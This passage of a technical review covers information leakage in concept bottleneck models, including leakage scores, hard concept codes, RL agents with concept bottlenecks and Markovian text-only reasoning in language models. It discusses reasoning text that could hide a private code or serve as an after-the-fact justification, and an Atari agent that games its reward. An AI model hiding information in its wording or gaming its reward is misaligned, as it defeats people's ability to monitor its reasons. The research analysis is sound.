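A leakage score is useful in practice if it predicts which models perform poorly when somebody corrects their concepts. To test this, Parisini and colleagues trained models with a range of λ values, some passing probabilities to the head and some passing logits. For each model they computed an intervention score, which is the accuracy of a separate head trained on true concepts minus the accuracy of the model's own head when given true concepts. A score of zero means that the two heads are equally accurate, and a high score means that corrections do harm.

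They compared their two scores with an older one, the Oracle Impurity Score (OIS). For each pair of concepts, OIS trains a small neural network to predict the true value of one concept from the learned score of the other, then checks how much better this works than predicting it from the other concept's true value. OIS does not take the label into account. The table gives each leakage score's correlation with the intervention score, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

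| Dataset | Concepts-task leakage | Interconcept leakage | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy (artificial table), weakly related concepts | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| TabularToy, strongly related concepts | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| dSprites (flat shapes), unrelated concepts | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| dSprites, strongly related concepts | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 3dshapes (coloured solids), unrelated concepts | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
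| 3dshapes, strongly related concepts | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| CUB (birds, 112 concepts) | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| HAM10K (skin lesions, 18 concepts) | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

Concepts-task leakage did better than OIS on all eight datasets, and its correlation was statistically significant on each. Parisini and colleagues write that both of their scores systematically outperform OIS, but in their own figures interconcept leakage is slightly behind OIS on three datasets. On skin lesions, the only medical task, the correlation was 0.49, so the score accounts for about a quarter of the variation in how models respond to correction.

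OIS was also well above zero for independently trained models with yes-or-no concepts, which Parisini and colleagues treat as free of leakage. It varied so much between repeated evaluations of the same model that it often could not separate a leaky model from a clean one. The Niche Impurity Score (NIS), a companion to OIS, tests whether a group of scores reveals a concept outside the group. Parisini and colleagues left NIS out of the correlation comparison but tried it on three pairs of models, where it tended to move in the wrong direction. It was also high for the models with yes-or-no concepts.

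The intervention score is an imperfect measure of leakage. Parisini and colleagues accept that a good result doesn't rule out leakage, though a bad one proves it, and they found concept embedding models with severe leakage and an intervention score of zero. The score also measures only what happens after someone has corrected every concept, whereas a doctor facing dozens of concepts will probably correct two or three.

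*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) examines these partial corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga had argued that leakage can be harmless if the model's extra representation holds all the label information that the listed concepts lack, and if information about each listed concept stays in that concept's own score. Verghese and colleagues prove that even when the second condition holds exactly and the first fails by an arbitrarily small amount, replacing a wrong concept value with the right one can raise the expected error by an arbitrarily large amount. The head has learned to use the extra representation together with the model's own concept values, including the wrong ones. A correction changes the concept value but not the extra representation, so the head may make a worse prediction from the new combination. In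 their experiments, training a model to do well when all concepts are corrected did not reliably prevent harm when only a few were.

### Why the estimates are unstable

The OR example was easy because every probability was known. In practice, researchers have to estimate mutual information from a sample. For a single score and a yes-or-no label, they could divide the range of the score into ten bins and count how many examples with each label fall in each bin. But the vectors in Parisini and colleagues' concept embedding models had 16 numbers each, and ten bins per number would make 10¹⁶ cells. The skin lesion dataset has 6,498 images, so almost every cell would be empty.

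Parisini and colleagues use the Kraskov-Stögbauer-Grassberger (KSG) estimator with three neighbours. Instead of sorting data into bins, it uses the distances between each data point and its nearest neighbours. With many dimensions, even the nearest neighbours are far away, so the estimator blurs the fine structure that carries the information. *MIST* (2025), which trains neural networks to estimate mutual information, found that KSG's estimates were too low in all its medium- and high-dimensional tests. Its own method needed more than 500 samples to be accurate in the higher-dimensional tests. According to *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025), the widely used neural estimator MINE has high variance, and a common approximation removes the guarantee that its result is a lower bound.

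Leakage is the difference between two such estimates, so any difference in their errors distorts the result. Subtracting the figure for a single yes-or-no value from the figure for a 16-number vector would mix leakage with the effect of dimension, and an estimate that is too low for the vector could hide a leak. Parisini and colleagues therefore dropped the baseline for embedding models and compared the vectors' mutual information with the label across models. This comparison can rank the models, but it doesn't measure how much of the information is leakage.

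The interconcept score also depends on how the researcher estimates the entropy in its denominator. The denominator uses a continuous score, which has no finite entropy in the ordinary sense because measuring it more finely keeps adding bits. Concepts-task leakage avoids this problem by dividing by the entropy of the label, which has a fixed number of classes.

Makonnen and colleagues avoid density estimation by training two classifiers, one that predicts the label from the true concepts and another that also uses the predicted scores. Each classifier's average loss is used to estimate an entropy, and the difference between the losses is the estimated leakage. They tested this method on artificial data with 50 or 200 concepts and controlled how much extra information the scores contained. The estimates generally fell when the true leakage fell, but how consistently they fell depended on the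 type of classifier. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, was the most reliable of the three types.

Some estimates were negative, which is impossible for mutual information. On average, a classifier's loss on new data is at least as large as the entropy it is used to estimate, and the excess depends on how well the classifier has learned. The second classifier has more inputs and can learn less well from a small sample, so its loss may be higher than the first's. It is harder to notice when a classifier cannot decode the hidden information, because the estimate will be near zero even if the model's own head can decode it. Makonnen and colleagues adjusted their classifiers' confidence to match how often the classifiers were right. This makes the losses better estimates of entropy but does not help a classifier find a code it has missed.

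### Leakage and reliance

Even a perfect estimate of leakage would leave open whether the label depends on the concepts. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, built a benchmark in which models sort pictures of fictional robots into two types, using body parts such as antennae and feet as concepts. On one set of concepts they computed the leakage scores for four designs:

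| Model | Concepts-task leakage | Interconcept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck model | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic concept bottleneck model | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based concept bottleneck model | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

The figures come from a single training run. The energy-based model, which rates how well an image, a set of concepts and a label fit together, has the best leakage scores. Until somebody intervenes, however, it predicts the label from the image. That prediction doesn't use the concept scores, so training does little to put extra information about the label into them. When Skirzyński and colleagues retrained the model without teaching it the concepts, its accuracy before any intervention rose by about eight points on average over four runs.

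They also tested whether the models relied on more than yes-or-no concept values. They rounded each model's own concept predictions to yes or no and put them back as if a person had supplied them. This left every yes-or-no answer unchanged, so a model that used only those answers would give the same label as before. On the concept set in the table, the energy-based model's accuracy fell by 6 points on the robots affected. It fell by 44.5 points when CLIP had supplied the concept labels for training, and a bottleneck model with CLIP-labelled concepts lost 11.3 points. Supplying the true values instead lowered the two CLIP-labelled models' accuracy by similar amounts, 43.2 and 14.7 points. Most of the drop in accuracy therefore came from losing whatever the models had been using besides the yes-or-no answers.

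This test detects dependence on something other than the stated values, but it doesn't distinguish extra information carried in the scores from information that bypasses them. Saralajew and colleagues distinguish the two with linear classifiers, called probes. They train one probe to predict the species from a model's concept scores and another to predict it from the rounded scores. The bypass gap is the model's own accuracy minus the first probe's accuracy. The encoding gap is the first probe's accuracy minus the second's.

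With per-picture labels, a concept embedding model identified 67.5% of species. A probe on its scores reached 52.2%, a bypass gap of 15.3 points, and a probe on the rounded scores reached 38.8%, an encoding gap of 13.5 points. A probe on the model's internal vectors reached 68.6%, so those vectors held the information missing from the displayed scores. A joint bottleneck model had gaps of 1.0 and 5.1 points. With majority-vote labels, the joint model's bypass gap was 3.6 points even though a standard bottleneck has no route around the scores, so gaps of this size are weak evidence of a bypass. Saralajew and colleagues point out that the model's head was trained together with the encoder while the probe was trained later, which may explain part of the difference.

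A bypass gap of zero would not prove reliance either. A model could decide from the image while its scores happened to contain enough information to predict the same label. To rule that out, a researcher has to change something and observe the effect. Saralajew and colleagues blurred the part of the bird that a concept refers to, such as the wing for a wing colour. The concept embedding model's score for that concept fell by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, barely more than when they blurred a random area, but the model's predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases.

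Leakage and reliance need separate tests because a model can have either without the other. Leakage is a property of the concept scores, while reliance is a property of how the label head uses them.

### What a measure for text would need

For a system that writes its reasons, the counterpart of a true concept value is the meaning of the text. Write M for that meaning, T for the exact words and A for the action. Makonnen and colleagues' measure then becomes

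I(A;T|M) = I(A;T) − I(A;M)

which is the information about the action that the wording carries beyond what the text means. The equality holds if the words determine the meaning. Suppose a driving model writes "the car ahead is braking" before gentle stops and "the vehicle in front is braking" before emergency stops, equally often. The two sentences mean the same, so a passenger learns nothing from the choice between them. A planner trained alongside the writer could learn the difference, and the wording would carry one full bit.

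Researchers can't compute this quantity the way they compute concept leakage. No dataset lists the meaning of each text as a set of values, and most sentences longer than a few words occur only once, so researchers can't estimate probabilities by counting. Turning each text into a long vector would bring back the problems of high-dimensional estimation. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It uses models that sort news articles from a photograph and an abstract, and it estimates concepts-task leakage in a form that can serve as a penalty during training. However, the text in this system is an input, and the bottleneck is still a list of concept scores.

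Paraphrasing tests for leakage without estimating the probabilities of sentences. A researcher rewrites the text without changing its meaning, gives the new version to the action stage with everything else unchanged, and compares the actions. If the rewriting picks "car" or "vehicle" at random, the planner in the example can no longer distinguish an emergency stop from a gentle one, and its paths change. The test measures how the planner uses the wording rather than what another classifier could extract from it.

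Even without leakage, a path may change because the paraphrase dropped a detail or because the planner handles unfamiliar phrasing badly. Human judges would therefore have to check that the versions mean the same, and several paraphrases are better than one. If the path stays the same, the planner may not be using the text at all, just as the energy-based model did not use its concepts. Only an edit that changes the meaning can rule that out. Paraphrasing also can't expose a code based on meaning. If "the sky is blue" signals braking, "the sky has a blue colour" may signal it just as well.

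## Hard concept codes: what they stop and what they cost

If a label head can use the difference between concept scores of 0.83 and 0.86, the simplest fix is to give it only "yes" or "no" for each concept. This limits capacity, the amount of information that the concept values can hold. Another fix is to train the encoder without the label, which removes the incentive to fill that capacity with information about the label. Researchers often apply both at once, which makes it hard to tell which one helped.

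### Capacity and incentive

Identifying one of 200 bird species takes log₂ 200 = 7.64 bits, so eight yes-or-no units are enough. The usual bird model has 112, and even a list of 22 concepts allows more than four million patterns. Suppose a designer trains the 112-concept model jointly, and the encoder uses eight units as a binary number for the species while predicting the other 104 concepts perfectly. Each of the eight would be wrong about half the time as a concept prediction, for an average of about four errors per photograph. Average concept accuracy would still be 96.4%, compared with 96.9% for the joint models of Koh and colleagues, so the average would not reveal the code.

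Rounding blocks the gradient from the label loss, but designers can work around this. A straight-through estimator computes the gradient as if there were no rounding. The REINFORCE method samples yes-or-no values and makes the samples that led to good predictions more likely. Either method restores the incentive. The same applies to any other discrete code, including text.

In independent training, the encoder gets no error signal from the label that could push it toward a code, and the head cannot learn a code because it trains on true concept values. The odd-or-even experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues showed that changing only the encoder's training is not enough.

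Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, compared several of these combinations on the bird photographs. On the Oracle Impurity Score, where lower is better, the results were 4.69 for joint models with continuous scores, 4.31 for joint models with yes-or-no values, and 3.77 for independent models with yes-or-no values. These differences are no larger than the variation between runs, and this score is the unreliable one that ignores the label, though the order is what we would expect if capacity and incentive both matter.

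Their accuracy figures are more informative. With continuous scores, jointly trained models identified the species 70.8% of the time and independently trained models 63.9%, so giving the encoder access to the label added 6.9 points. With yes-or-no values it added only 0.6 points, from 64.4% to 65.0%. So although a yes-or-no code has room to encode the species, these joint models made little use of that room. One possible reason is that training through discrete values is difficult. Another is that all 112 concepts were available, and in this dataset the true concepts already identify the species, so a hidden code had little to add.

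### Hard models with better concept predictions

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) includes both remedies in its definition of a hard CBM. The head accepts only yes-or-no values, and the encoder and head train independently. To classify an input, the model samples 200 lists of yes-or-no values from the encoder's probabilities, runs the head on each list and averages the results. Raising a concept's probability from 0.8 to 0.9 still affects the answer, but only by making "yes" more common among the lists.

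They tested the design on the birds and on hospital records. The hospital task used 22 concepts, such as "severe fever", to predict an early warning score from 0 to 15. Staff use this score to spot patients who are deteriorating. The table gives accuracy in percent. A set of concepts counts as right only if every concept in it is right.

| Model | Hospital: all concepts | Hospital: score | Birds: all concepts | Birds: species |
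|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous, independent | 38.7 | 45.9 | 48.1 | 72.8 |
| Continuous, sequential | 38.7 | 47.6 | 46.1 | 73.9 |
| Continuous, joint, λ = 1 | 38.7 | 48.0 | 47.7 | 75.4 |
| Continuous, joint, λ = 0.1 | 35.6 | 48.0 | 47.9 | 82.7 |
| Continuous, joint, λ = 0.01 | 32.1 | 47.9 | 0.1 | 82.1 |
| Hard | 38.7 | 46.6 | 68.0 | 79.5 |
| Hard, autoregressive | 41.0 | 48.5 | 81.4 | 81.7 |

The joint model with λ = 0.01 identified 82.1% of the birds but got the full list of concepts right for only one photograph in a thousand, so its head must have used something other than accurate concepts.

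On the hospital records, the hard model was 1.4 points less accurate than the best joint models. The bird comparison is harder to interpret because the hard model had a two-layer head and 150 rounds of training (200 for the autoregressive version), while the continuous ones had a linear head and 60 rounds. The encoders of the hard model and the continuous independent model learn from the same concept labels without the species, yet one got all the concepts right 68.0% of the time and the other 48.1%. Yes-or-no values cannot explain that gap because they only affect what happens after the encoder. When Galliamov and colleagues trained these designs for 100 rounds each, the independent hard model was 6.4 points behind the continuous joint model.

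Havasi and colleagues attribute part of hard codes' lower accuracy to encoders that predict each concept separately. If a photograph doesn't show clearly whether an animal has fur or scales, the encoder might give each a probability of one half. A quarter of the concept lists drawn from these probabilities will then include both, and another quarter neither. The head was trained only on real animals, so its output for such lists is not meaningful. A head trained independently of the encoder cannot learn to correct for this, as a jointly trained one can.

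Their autoregressive encoder predicts the concepts in order, each from the image and the values already drawn, so a list that has "fur" is unlikely to get "scales" as well. This raised the hard model's accuracy to 48.5% on the hospital records, above every continuous model, and to 81.7% on the birds, one point below the best joint model. But a round of training on the hospital data took 173 seconds instead of 27.

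The bird result may also have a less favourable explanation: concept labels are shared within a species, so the encoder could be recognising the species and filling in its usual concepts. Such an encoder would get the concepts and the species right about equally often, and the two accuracies are 81.4% and 81.7%. That doesn't prove the autoregressive model works this way. If it does, it infers the concepts from the species, even though it is built to predict the species from the concepts.

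Havasi and colleagues also replaced predicted concepts with their true values, one group at a time. Sequential and joint models with continuous scores quickly got worse, while the hard models and the independent model with continuous scores improved. Training the two parts independently therefore seems to matter more for corrections than rounding does.

### Side channels that can be switched off

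A hard model cannot make up for concepts missing from its list. Havasi and colleagues therefore added unnamed yes-or-no units, 20 for the hospital task and 100 for the birds. Mahinpei and colleagues had found that a spare unit did not stop leakage, because the label loss also reached the named units. In Havasi and colleagues' model, the label loss trains only the unnamed units and the head, and the head receives the true values of the named concepts during training, so nothing trains the named units to carry extra information.

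With some concepts withheld, this model matched the accuracy of a leaky joint model. On the hospital records, corrections worked exactly as well as in a hard model trained on all the concepts, although Koh and colleagues had worried that a side channel might encode the label and make corrections useless. On the birds, corrections were less effective when only one or two groups of concepts were corrected, but the gap soon closed as more groups were corrected.

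The unnamed units are still a second route from the image to the label, and a hundred of them could hold the species many times over. What makes this side channel unusual is that a user can switch it off. A small extra network estimates the unnamed units from the named concepts alone, and the head then works without any further information from the image. Comparing predictions with and without the side channel gives a completeness score,

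C = I(y;c) / I(y;c,x)

which is the share of the available information about the label that the named concepts supply. A score of 0.6 would mean that 40% of it is missing from the list. The score describes a whole dataset, so it can warn a hospital that its concept list is inadequate, but it cannot show whether one patient's prediction depended on the side channel.

### Making extra information expensive

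A designer can keep the scores continuous instead of rounding them, and penalise any information they carry beyond the concept. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out that the ordinary concept loss trains a unit to encode its concept but doesn't penalise it for encoding more. A unit could in principle encode the entire image and still satisfy the loss.

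The minimal CBM adds a penalty on I(Zⱼ;X|Cⱼ), the information that unit j contains about the image once the true value of concept j is known. For yes-or-no concepts, each unit has a target of +3 when its concept is present and −3 when it is absent. The model adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the encoder's output f, and the penalty is (f − target)²/2.

Suppose the encoder outputs 2.5 for one winged species and 3.5 for another. Without noise, the head could always tell them apart, which is a full bit of information if the species are equally common. With noise, the two ranges of values overlap heavily. The penalty is 0.5²/2 = 0.125 nats, and the average penalty is an upper limit on the extra information, so the unit can carry at most 0.18 bits about which species it is. Moving the outputs further apart would let the unit carry more, but the penalty grows with the square of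 the distance. The noise therefore limits capacity, while the penalty, weighted by γ, counteracts the incentive that joint training creates.

Almudévar and colleagues tested the method by withholding some known features of each picture from the concept list and checking how well the units still predicted them. The table gives label accuracy and the percentage of the uncertainty about the withheld features that the units removed beyond what the true concepts did.

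| Dataset | Extra information, ordinary CBM | Extra information, minimal CBM (high γ) | Label accuracy, ordinary CBM | Label accuracy, minimal CBM (high γ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (objects on a robot arm) | 28.1 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 24.9 |
| Shapes3D (coloured solids) | 18.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects and animals) | 18.5 | 17.6 | 73.8 | 70.5 |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8 | 2.4 | 77.6 | 73.5 |
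| AwA2 (50 animal classes) | 1.4 | 0.7 | 91.1 | 88.7 |

On the two controlled datasets, the strongest penalty removed all the measured leakage, and label accuracy fell to roughly the level the concepts could support. Almudévar and colleagues consider this drop expected, since the ordinary model had reached 100% by using information outside its concepts. Concept accuracy barely changed. But the penalty removed much less leakage on ordinary photographs, and almost none on CIFAR-10. The researchers acknowledge that leakage is difficult to remove completely when pictures vary a lot.

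Even the controlled results need careful interpretation. With a weak penalty on Shapes3D, the units removed only 2.5% of the uncertainty about the withheld features, the colours of the floor and wall. Yet the model still identified the shape correctly every time, compared with about 30% of the time for models restricted to yes-or-no concepts. The units must have carried information about the shape, which this measure did not test for.

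On CIFAR-10 and the bird dataset, minimal CBMs with a low or medium penalty benefited most from corrections, especially when some concepts remained uncorrected. An ordinary CBM sometimes got worse as corrections accumulated. On AwA2, where every model leaked little, the choice of model made almost no difference.

Galliamov and colleagues instead penalize I(X;C), all the information the concept layer holds about the image, including what legitimately belongs to the concepts. Their training objective also rewards the concept layer for predicting the label. A species number encoded in that layer would do well on both terms, because it is compact and predicts the label perfectly, so only the concept loss discourages it.

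Their results are still good, and they go against the expectation that reducing leakage lowers accuracy. On the birds, the continuous joint model's accuracy rose from 70.8% to about 72.7%, while its impurity score fell from 4.69 to about 2.0. Its accuracy averaged over different numbers of corrected concept groups rose from 54% to about 65%. The independent hard model's impurity score hardly changed, as expected if there was little leakage to remove, but its species accuracy rose from 64.4% to about 69%. The same hard model became slightly less accurate on AwA2.

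It is less clear that the penalty works for the reason given. Galliamov and colleagues tried six penalty strengths and found no consistent pattern. They also estimated the information in each layer and found that some ordinary CBMs had compressed the image more than the penalised models. The penalty may be improving training in some other way.

### The case for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga questions whether designers should try to eliminate leakage. A strict bottleneck can be accurate only if the concepts contain everything in the image that matters for the label, and real concept lists rarely do. Experts cannot anticipate every useful concept, and labelling each one is expensive. Lists written by language models do not solve this, since bottlenecks built on them are usually still less accurate than ordinary networks.

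He demonstrates the problem with 22 of the 112 bird concepts. An independently trained CBM identified 47.6% of species. A hybrid model, which added 500 unlabelled units to the 22 named ones, identified 73.3%. The two models predicted the named concepts about equally well, with AUCs of 0.939 and 0.937.

The head of such a hybrid can rely entirely on the 500 units, so that correcting a named concept has little effect. Espinosa Zarlenga adds a second label loss to prevent this. At each training step, the procedure replaces the 22 predicted concept values with the true ones, leaves the other units unchanged, and measures how well the head predicts the species. A model can lower this loss by using the true concepts and drawing on the other units for information the concepts lack. With a strong weight on this loss, the hybrid model responded well to corrections and kept its accuracy.

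The loss does not force that outcome, because a head that ignored the named concepts could also score well if the 500 units predicted the species by themselves. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that networks tend to learn the simplest solution available, and that using concepts already supplied is simpler than encoding them again elsewhere. To support this, he trained an ordinary network with no concept loss and overwrote 22 of its units with true concept values in the same way. Afterwards, each unit's own output predicted its assigned concept with an average AUC of 0.81. This is good evidence for the tendency but does not guarantee it in any particular model.

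### Can a reader still trace the decision?

Parisini and colleagues call a CBM interpretable only if a person can trace its output entirely to meaningful concepts. A model with 500 unnamed inputs fails that test. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that the problem is the incomplete concept list, because no model with such a list can fully explain its predictions.

That reply confuses explaining the species with explaining the prediction. The 22 concepts in a strict model cannot explain what makes a bird a particular species if the deciding feature is not among them. But the model's prediction follows from the values of those concepts and the weights of the head, so a reader can work out how it arose, even when it is wrong. In the hybrid model, the same 22 values can lead to different predictions, because the prediction also depends on 500 unnamed numbers.

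He also compares the two heads by listing, for each species, the five inputs with the largest weights. The lists for the hybrid and the strict model share 4.31 entries on average, almost as many as the 4.45 shared by two strict models trained from different random starting points. Without the second label loss, the overlap is only 2.01. The two heads therefore weight the most important concepts similarly. But many small weights can together contribute more than a few large ones. If every input lies between 0 and 1, five weights of 1 add at most 5 to a species' total, while 500 weights of 0.02 can add 10. The largest weights alone therefore cannot show how much of a given prediction came from the named concepts.

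The unnamed part appears substantial, because after several corrections the hybrid model was more accurate than the strict model was with all 22 true concepts. Some of the hybrid model's correct answers must therefore depend on information outside the list, and a reader can't tell whether the answer for a particular photograph is one of them. The hybrid model is a good choice for a birdwatcher who wants a better answer after correcting a wing colour, but not for someone who has to establish why the model chose a species.

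Even for corrections, the second loss does not reliably prevent the harm from partial corrections described in the previous section. Verghese and colleagues, who include Espinosa Zarlenga, found that this harm tends to be greater when the concept list is less complete. They propose adding a loss that penalises any rise in label error when another concept is corrected, regardless of which concepts were corrected before it. Using both losses made this harm much rarer and smaller without reducing accuracy.

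In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) extend each correction to the unnamed units by learning how they vary with the concepts. Suppose a concept's logit has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with the logit of an unnamed unit. If a correction raises the concept's logit by 4, the model raises its estimate of the unnamed unit's logit by 0.5 × 4 = 2. Marcou and colleagues report that their model is more accurate than competing models when the concept list is incomplete, and that corrections remain effective. The unnamed units take yes-or-no values, but there are 20 of them, and 8 are enough to give each of 200 species its own code. Here too, the training loss must keep the unnamed units from encoding the species directly, because their limited capacity does not.

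### Concept bottlenecks in game-playing agents

In an agent that plays a game, the head chooses a move instead of a label, and it learns from the score. *Prism* (2026) puts a concept bottleneck in an agent that plays Go. To test which concepts matter, the experimenters replaced the agent's move with a random legal one whenever a given concept was active. For one concept, active in 15.4% of positions, this cut the win rate from 100% to 51.8%. For most of the others, the win rate changed by less than five percentage points. The result identifies positions where a good move is essential, but a random move there would lower the win rate whatever the concept meant. A separate test in *Prism* changes the concept itself and counts how often the move changes, which is more direct evidence of whether the agent uses the concept.

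In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built agents whose reasons a person can follow step by step. The first stage lists the objects on the screen with properties such as position and size. The second uses fixed formulas to compute relations such as distance and speed. A small neural network learns to choose moves from these values, and the researchers then convert it into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests. The game score trains only the network that chooses moves, so training on the score cannot push extra information into the concepts.

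In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The decision tree showed that the agent chose its moves largely from the vertical distance between its own paddle and the opponent's, though one would expect a good player to watch the ball. The game's designers had programmed the opponent to follow the ball with a slight delay, and Delfosse and colleagues found a 99.6% correlation between the vertical positions of the two. The opponent's paddle was therefore an excellent guide to the ball's position, and possibly more dependable than the ball itself, which flickers on the screen.

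To check this reading of the tree, they hid the opponent while it kept playing. The agent's score fell to the level of random moves, as did the scores of ordinary deep networks without a bottleneck, which had learned the same shortcut. Saliency maps for those networks had highlighted the player, the ball and the opponent, which made their play look sensible. The maps showed that the opponent mattered but not how the networks used it.

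Delfosse and colleagues then removed the opponent from the list of objects and retrained the agent. It could now play with the opponent hidden, and it averaged 17.5 points in the normal game, compared with 17.2 before. They had also dropped features they considered irrelevant, such as colour, so the small difference in score doesn't measure the opponent's importance, but the result does show that the agent could play well without that cue.

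Leakage measures would not have found this problem. The opponent's position was accurate and had its ordinary meaning, and anything the model could infer from it about the ball followed from the rules of the game. Kalampalikis and colleagues list the use of irrelevant concepts as a separate cause of leakage, alongside concept values that carry extra information. Neither rounding the concepts nor training the encoder separately prevents this use. In Pong, a person had to read the decision rule and recognise that it was wrong.

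The rule was readable partly because the setting was favourable. The game's memory supplied the objects almost without error, although neural versions of the agents also coped with simulated detection errors in every game but one. Using a decision tree also helped. When the researchers removed the computed relations, trees did worse in six of nine games but neural networks in only one, because a network can work out distances from positions internally, where no reader can see them. Choosing which concepts to remove also takes judgement. In Boxing, the agent with a shortened list scored 69.0, while the one with the full list scored 97.1.

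In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue a young kangaroo, but the tree showed that the agent stayed at the bottom punching monkeys. Punching monkeys earns more points than the rescue, so there was no misleading concept to remove. Delfosse and colleagues had to add a reward for moving towards the young kangaroo, and the agent then completed the level.

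## Text as the only route from input to answer

A hard bottleneck can use text instead of the concept list. In the Markovian models of Viteri and colleagues, one stage writes a text about a question and another answers it from that text alone.

### How Markovian training works

One network does both jobs. Write q for the question, T for the text and a for the answer. As the writer, the network gives each possible text a probability u(T | q). As the answering stage, it gives each possible answer a probability π(a | T). The probability of a particular text and answer is then

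P(T, a | q) = u(T | q) · π(a | T)

In an ordinary reasoning model the last factor would be π(a | q, T), because the question stays in view.

The training reward compares the model with a frozen copy of itself from before training. The copy writes its own text T′ about the same question, and π′ is the probability it gives the correct answer after reading only T′:

R = ln π(a | T) − ln π′(a | T′)

If the correct answer has a probability of 0.8 given the new text and 0.2 given the old one, the reward is ln 4, or about 1.39. The formula doesn't include any measure of the reasoning itself, so any text that makes the correct answer easier to predict gets a higher reward.

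For each question the model writes several texts, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Training also adjusts how the network answers, so the writing and answering stages learn together, like the two parts of a jointly trained concept bottleneck model. Training them jointly creates an incentive for a private code between them.

Two constraints work against such a code. A penalty with a weight of 0.1 grows as the model's texts become less like those the frozen copy would write, which should keep them close to ordinary language. The texts are also limited to 50 tokens for some tasks and 100 or 150 for others.

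Viteri and colleagues illustrate the effect with an encyclopedia article on apoptosis, a form of cell death. The model reads 200 tokens of the article, writes up to 50, and predicts the next 100 from what it wrote. Before training, the model commented on the article's formal style. After training, it summarised the definition of apoptosis, which is far more useful for predicting the next tokens. *RLP* (2025) applies a related reward during pretraining, which increases with the amount of information a chain of thought adds about the next token.

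### What the bottleneck costs in accuracy

The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta. The table gives accuracy in percent before training, after Markovian training, and after the same training with the question still visible to the model.

| Task | Before training | Text only | Text and question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths word problems) | 19.6 | 57.1 | 63.3 |
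| ARC-Challenge (school science, multiple choice) | 36.1 | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects, multiple choice) | 21.4 | 55.5 | 68.7 |
| SVAMP (short arithmetic word problems) | 18.0 | 42.3 | 43.3 |
| Adding fifteen numbers | 1.0 | 98.0 | 97.0 |

On three of the five tasks, hiding the question made no clear difference. It cost about 6 points on GSM8K and 13 on MMLU.

Some of that loss in accuracy comes from the training recipe. When Viteri and colleagues stopped the reward from directly adjusting the answering stage, the text-only model reached 62.2% on GSM8K, almost as high as the model that saw the question. The same change lowered MMLU accuracy to 46.6%, but another variant raised it to 62.8%. Picking the best recipe for each task after the fact overstates how well the text-only model performs, but these results suggest that hiding the question need not lower MMLU accuracy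 by 13 points.

Part of the improvement from the low starting scores is probably that the model learned to finish within 100 tokens. In one GSM8K problem, the largest frog weighs 120 pounds, ten times as much as the smallest, and the task is to find the difference. The untrained model's text ended after an explanation of the problem and the equation 10x = 120. The trained model's text included the calculations 120 / 10 = 12 and 120 − 12 = 108 and the answer, 108 pounds.

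The recipe does not always work. Qwen3 4B, a smaller model from Alibaba, improved from 13.0% to 71.6% on GSM8K but only from 0.0% to 0.5% on the addition task.

### Corrupting the text and giving it to other models

To test whether answers depend on the text, Viteri and colleagues damaged it in five ways: deleting random tokens, replacing characters, replacing digits, and cutting tokens from the start or the end. They did this at five levels of severity and compared the harm to the text-only model with the harm to the model that could also see the question.

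On average across all types of damage, the text-only model lost 25.0 points more than the other model on ARC-Challenge, 11.2 more on SVAMP, 5.3 more on GSM8K and 4.4 more on MMLU. This result follows partly from the design, because a model that receives only the text has to do badly when that text is destroyed.

The exception was addition, where the text-only model lost 1.5 points less than the model that could see the question. Replacing a fifth of the characters in the written working eliminated about half of each model's correct answers. Viteri and colleagues suggest that the intact question may lower accuracy further because it contradicts the garbled running totals. The model that could have gone back to the question relied just as heavily on its working, so when a task needs written working, the text can matter even with only a soft bottleneck.

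On ARC-Challenge, cutting tokens from the start of the text hurt the text-only model 43.9 points more than the other model, while cutting from the end hurt it only 6.9 points more. This is less reassuring, because the same pattern would arise if the model named its choice in the first few words and used the remaining tokens to defend it. The published figures are differences between two models, so they don't show whether this happened, but reading a sample of the texts would.

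Llama's texts also helped other models. As training went on, Mistral, Phi-3.5 Mini and the much older and smaller GPT-2 assigned higher probabilities to the correct GSM8K answers when given these texts, and the increases roughly tracked Llama's own. Viteri and colleagues argue that GPT-2 could not interpret a sophisticated private code, so the texts must carry their information in ordinary language.

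That is good evidence against a private code but weak evidence that the texts record reasons, because a reader could get the answer from a text that ends with "108 more pounds" just by copying the number.

### Why sufficient text can still be an afterthought

Viteri and colleagues claim that the bottleneck ensures the text is sufficient for the answer, but not that the text mirrors how the model reached it. They accept that the model could work out the answer while reading the question and then write a justification, but they think the length cap and the penalty for unusual text make this unlikely in practice.

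The length cap does little to keep a short answer out of the text. Llama 3.1 picks each token from about 128,000 possibilities, so one token can carry up to log₂ 128,000 ≈ 17 bits, and 50 tokens can carry up to 850. A choice among eight driving actions takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits, which fits in a single token, so any cap that leaves room for a reason also leaves room for the choice. The cap works in the encyclopedia task because the model has to predict 100 tokens from a 50-token text, so it cannot write the continuation out in advance.

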